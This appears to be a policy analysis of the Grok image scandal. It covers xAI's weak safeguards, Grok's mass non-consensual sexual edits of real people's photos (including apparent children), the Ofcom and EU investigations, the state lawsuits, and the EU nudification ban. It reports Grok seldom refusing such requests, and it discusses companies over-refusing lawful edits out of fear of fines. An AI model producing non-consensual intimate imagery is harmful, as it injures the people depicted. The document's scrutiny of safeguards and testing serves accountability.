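xAI first faced pressure to grow, then loosened its rules and did not act on warnings, and Grok went on to produce large numbers of sexual images. Musk praised Grok's rising use as criticism mounted. This sequence is consistent with xAI having weakened its safeguards to gain users, as the state lawsuits allege. Virginia's complaint calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

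The metric is weaker evidence because a request for a bikini edit takes only a few seconds, while a sexual companion that keeps someone talking for an hour adds 3,600 active seconds. "User active seconds" therefore explains xAI's sexual companions, which the Post found had instructions to hold users' attention, better than the editing of strangers' photographs. Those edits could have served a broader aim of drawing people to X. X's head of product announced on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the network's highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

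Commercial pressure alone does not explain why Grok had so few protections. Rival companies also wanted growth, and OpenAI gained millions of users from image generation in 2025 while refusing to edit realistic photographs of children. Musk had long marketed Grok as edgier than competitors he considered "woke", and he might have wanted looser rules even if they had attracted no users. Thin staffing and confusion between X's and xAI's teams could also have led to the release of a dangerous feature without anyone deciding to accept the risk.

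The Post also reports that Grok's downloads rose in January, but this shows at most that the company benefited, not what anyone intended in December. X's slow response suggests intent more strongly, though disorganisation could also explain it. Restricting the feature to paying users required no new classifier, yet X took about ten days from the start of the surge to do it, and Grok posted millions of images in that time.

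The available evidence suggests that the drive for engagement probably helped loosen xAI's rules on sexual content. It does not establish that anyone left out a particular check on edited photographs to increase use. Internal records could settle this by showing whether xAI tested the editing feature on photographs of real people before release, and whether it rejected a proposed block because of the effect on traffic. The lawsuits may reveal such records.

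### The checks that other companies used

Grok's public images show that several protections xAI's rivals had described were missing or too weak to matter. They don't prove that xAI had no filters, because any images it blocked would not be public.

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o's image feature nine months earlier with a ban on editing realistic photographs of children. Bouchaud found Grok-edited images of children who appeared to be under five, including one that began with a request to show a little girl in a swimsuit. A working ban like OpenAI's would have stopped that edit however the request was worded.

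The chat model should also have refused. Rival chatbots refused the Reuters prompts, citing the lack of consent, while Grok seldom refused. Bouchaud concludes that request filtering was also insufficient, giving the example of an instruction to replace a Nazi flag with an Islamic State flag. X later blocked most bikini requests on Grok's public account, which suggests that it could have installed at least a basic prompt filter before launch.

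X compared pictures with a database of known abuse images, but Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an AI-edited image does not automatically trigger a match. OpenAI had also run Thorn's classifier on finished pictures.

X could have run a broader check on finished pictures before they appeared. Three outside groups used AI models to sort Grok's images after publication, and one sorted more than half a million. A similar model with 90% recall would have held back about 2.7 million of the Center's 3 million images. It would also have blocked many harmless swimwear pictures, so xAI would have needed to apply it mainly to edits of real photographs.

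The simplest protection would have been to let Grok alter a picture only with the poster's permission. This would have required no AI, because X knows which account posted a photograph and which account is asking for an edit. A group of 35 attorneys general later made a similar request, that all X users be able to control whether Grok may edit their content, according to the DC Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. A determined user could still have saved the photograph and uploaded it from another account, but that takes more effort than tagging Grok under a stranger's selfie, and the altered picture would no longer have appeared directly below the original post.

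## Investigations and new laws after Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok in response to the sexualised pictures. A government can impose a block without working out which safeguard failed, and the block gives the company an immediate reason to fix the problem. But it stops lawful use too, and anyone with a virtual private network can get round it.

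Britain, the European Union and the United States rely more on ongoing duties. None of the laws below sets a maximum failure rate for an image generator, so the last column is an inference from the wording of each duty.

| Law | What a company has to do | Evidence that would help its case |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it swiftly | a risk assessment that predates the feature, and removal times |
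| EU Digital Services Act | identify, analyse and reduce the risks of a very large platform | a yearly risk report that covers the chatbot |
| EU AI Act | keep off the market any system that lacks reasonable safeguards against making non-consensual intimate images or CSAM | tests of the finished product, and records of faults and repairs |
| US Take It Down Act | remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | the time of each report and each removal |

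### Ofcom's investigation of X

On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation into the company that provides X (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, such as intimate image abuse and CSAM, took proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and removed it quickly.

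Ofcom is also asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). One-click editing of other people's photographs looks like a significant change. If X has no assessment from before late December 2025, it will struggle to show that it considered the risk in time.

After X blocked Grok's public account from making intimate images, Ofcom (2026) called the change "a welcome development" but continued to investigate what had gone wrong.

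On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The duties in question apply to services where users can encounter other users' content. X is such a service, but a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it generally is not. The investigation therefore does not settle whether Grok's separate app and website were safe.

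Digital Policy Alert also records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices. This gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on what the company reports. But the tests came after the January blocks, so they cannot directly show how Grok behaved during the surge.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes CSAM. It had found that accounts without a verified adult age could reach some age-restricted pornography under specific conditions, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them.

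As of that update, Ofcom had not found that X broke the law over Grok. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe X did, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, if the breach continues, a court can order internet providers to block a service or payment companies to withdraw their services from it.

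### The Commission's case and X's risk reports

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for risks from their services before harm occurs. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the Grok episode as a crucial opportunity to test existing EU law.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok is a separate service. The reports are public, so anyone can check the omission. The Commission must decide whether it broke the law, and had not decided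 by early December.

Vergnolle also found that X's reports addressed risks to children mainly through age checks and minors' access to the platform. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X judged that its controls were managing it. Vergnolle contrasts this rating with the at least 23,000 CSAM images she says Grok generated. She overstates the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, which included images of children in swimwear. But if X's reports should have covered Grok, they would be inadequate even if the number were much lower.

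A better report would have given the Commission a written prediction to compare with what happened. It might not have prevented the surge, since a company can describe a danger accurately and still launch the feature.

### Lawsuits and the French suspicion

Oregon and Virginia sued over the images in November 2026, and Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were deliberate. Vergnolle cites further allegations by plaintiffs that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on CSAM. No court findings support any of these allegations so far.

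The allegation about guardrails is easier to test, because OpenAI had publicly described its checks nine months before the surge. But one company's practice does not establish an industry standard, and other mainstream chatbots had also produced bikini deepfakes. A court would need to see the training data itself to test the claim about it. Grok's pictures could not prove that claim, because a model can produce CSAM without having trained on any.

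French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Proof that Grok's safeguards were weak would not establish that motive. Musk promoted Grok during the surge, which is consistent with the suspicion but also with ordinary enthusiasm for his own product. Private messages about investors or the company's valuation would be much stronger evidence. X's shares did not trade on a stock exchange at the time, so prosecutors cannot simply look for a jump in the price.

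### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, after a valid report. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that British rules now set the same limit, while the EU has no fixed deadline.

A duty to remove content is comparatively easy to check because the times of the report and the removal can both be recorded. But a company can log a removal while the image is still online. Some of Grok's pictures stayed online after X removed the posts, so an inspector would have to check the image file as well as the post.

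The Act's removal deadline also would not have slowed Grok down. At the Center's average of 190 sexualised pictures a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 in the 48 hours before the deadline. Many would not have qualified for removal, since some showed invented people and others showed only swimwear.

Victims also have to find the pictures before they can report them. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. The 46 women are about one in six of the female members, but the count includes pages that only advertised an AI tool beside a politician's biography, and traces of sites that no longer existed. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online. Shultz and colleagues conclude that the law should act earlier, against the tools and the companies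 that support them.

### What the EU ban covers

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, takes this earlier approach. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, prohibits supplying or using AI to make realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that make CSAM, with an exception for lawful work such as authorised testing.

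The ban applies to providers in two situations. The first is when a system is intended for such material, as a nudification app is. The second, which can cover a general chatbot, is when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider therefore does not break the law merely because its system fails once unexpectedly or can draw nudity.

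Euronews (2026) reported in May, when the agreement was still provisional, that developers would have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. The final European Union text is more flexible and lists refusal training, prompt checks and filters on finished images among the possible measures. Under it, providers should also correct misuse they observe or others report.

The definition of an intimate image is narrower than the definitions in most counts of Grok's pictures.

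| Picture made without the subject's consent | Covered by the ban on intimate material? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude edit of an identifiable woman | yes |
| A realistic picture of her in sexually explicit activity | yes |
| A realistic edit of her in a bikini that reveals no intimate parts | no |
| A cartoonish or physically impossible body | no |
| A realistic nude of an invented person | no |
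| An existing nude photograph of her, only made brighter | no |

The third row means the ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. A regulator therefore could not use the Center's 3 million images, or the 82% of prompts that produced a sexualised picture for Reuters, as a count of violations. Other laws, such as those on privacy and a person's right to their image, may still protect the woman in the bikini picture.

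Users break the ban only if they intentionally use a system to make the forbidden material, not if they accidentally get such an image while making something else. A provider can also test its safeguards on photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly consented to the resulting images.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky explains that the higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €700 million. If a nudification site with €2 million in turnover counts as a small company, its maximum fine is €140,000, which may not deter an operator who expects to avoid detection for a few years.

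Who enforces the rules also depends on the company. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission also has powers over AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. The assessment of those systems starts with the platform's risk reports under the DSA, so the regulator would lose its usual starting point if the reports left out a chatbot.

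National authorities supervise most other systems. While the ban was still a proposal, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that only eight member states had designated an authority for this work. Even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Only a few countries, including Italy and Denmark, had done so.

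Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. It was too early to judge the law, but the result shows that most of the sites had not left the EU market on their own.

### Whether a new ban was needed

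Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. X already had a duty to identify and reduce its risks. If X's risk reports should have covered Grok, the Commission could have acted without a new ban. A new law also does not give regulators more staff or protect them from the American political pressure that Vergnolle describes.

The case for the ban is that the older laws have gaps. Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The ban also applies before anyone shares a picture, and it covers chatbots that show pictures only to the user. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues in its notice that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

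Vergnolle's objection is therefore strong for Grok on X, where the Commission already had a law to enforce, but much weaker for nudification sites and private apps. The two laws can also support each other. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. An operator outside Europe may ignore a fine, but it loses customers if people can't find or install its app.

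### Judging "reasonable" safeguards

Mantzarlis tested ten nudification sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the picture showed nobody identifiable, the results did not themselves break the ban. The sites' main safeguard appeared to be asking users to tick a box or accept a warning to confirm that they had consent.

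Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal protection for tests with photographs donated for this purpose. A tester could upload a donated photograph without giving the site proof of consent. If the site still generated a nude image of the donor, it would do the same for a user without consent. The test would not harm the donor.

Chatbots are harder to judge because they have many safeguards that each work some of the time. The European Union's text treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but it does not define a sufficient reduction.

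Courts often decide what is reasonable without a numerical limit, and some cases would be easy. If a chatbot produced intimate images for most plain requests that mentioned a lack of consent, while its rivals refused them all, the provider would struggle to argue that its safeguards were state of the art. A fixed limit could also become outdated or encourage companies to test with easy prompts.

Compliance with the ban is hard to judge for systems that fail occasionally. In OpenAI's tests, Images 2.0 would have passed a 1% limit on the unsafe-shown rate in April and failed it in September. Samples are also small, so Images 2.5 Sunburst's low score on sexual prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. OpenAI's sexual category covers much more than nude edits of real people, so even a precise score would not measure compliance with the ban.

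Companies that are unsure what the ban covers have a reason to refuse too much, because they can be fined for forbidden images but not for wrongful refusals. They might block medical illustrations or clothes-fitting tools that the law allows. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but warned that it needed careful drafting to protect legitimate uses.

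Regulators could agree on a test method without first agreeing on a pass mark. Independent testers could use volunteers' photographs and secret prompts, try each request several times, and include lawful edits to count wrongful refusals. Running the same test on every major chatbot would show the state of the art, and a provider far behind the others would have to explain why. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so testers and companies can propose such a method.
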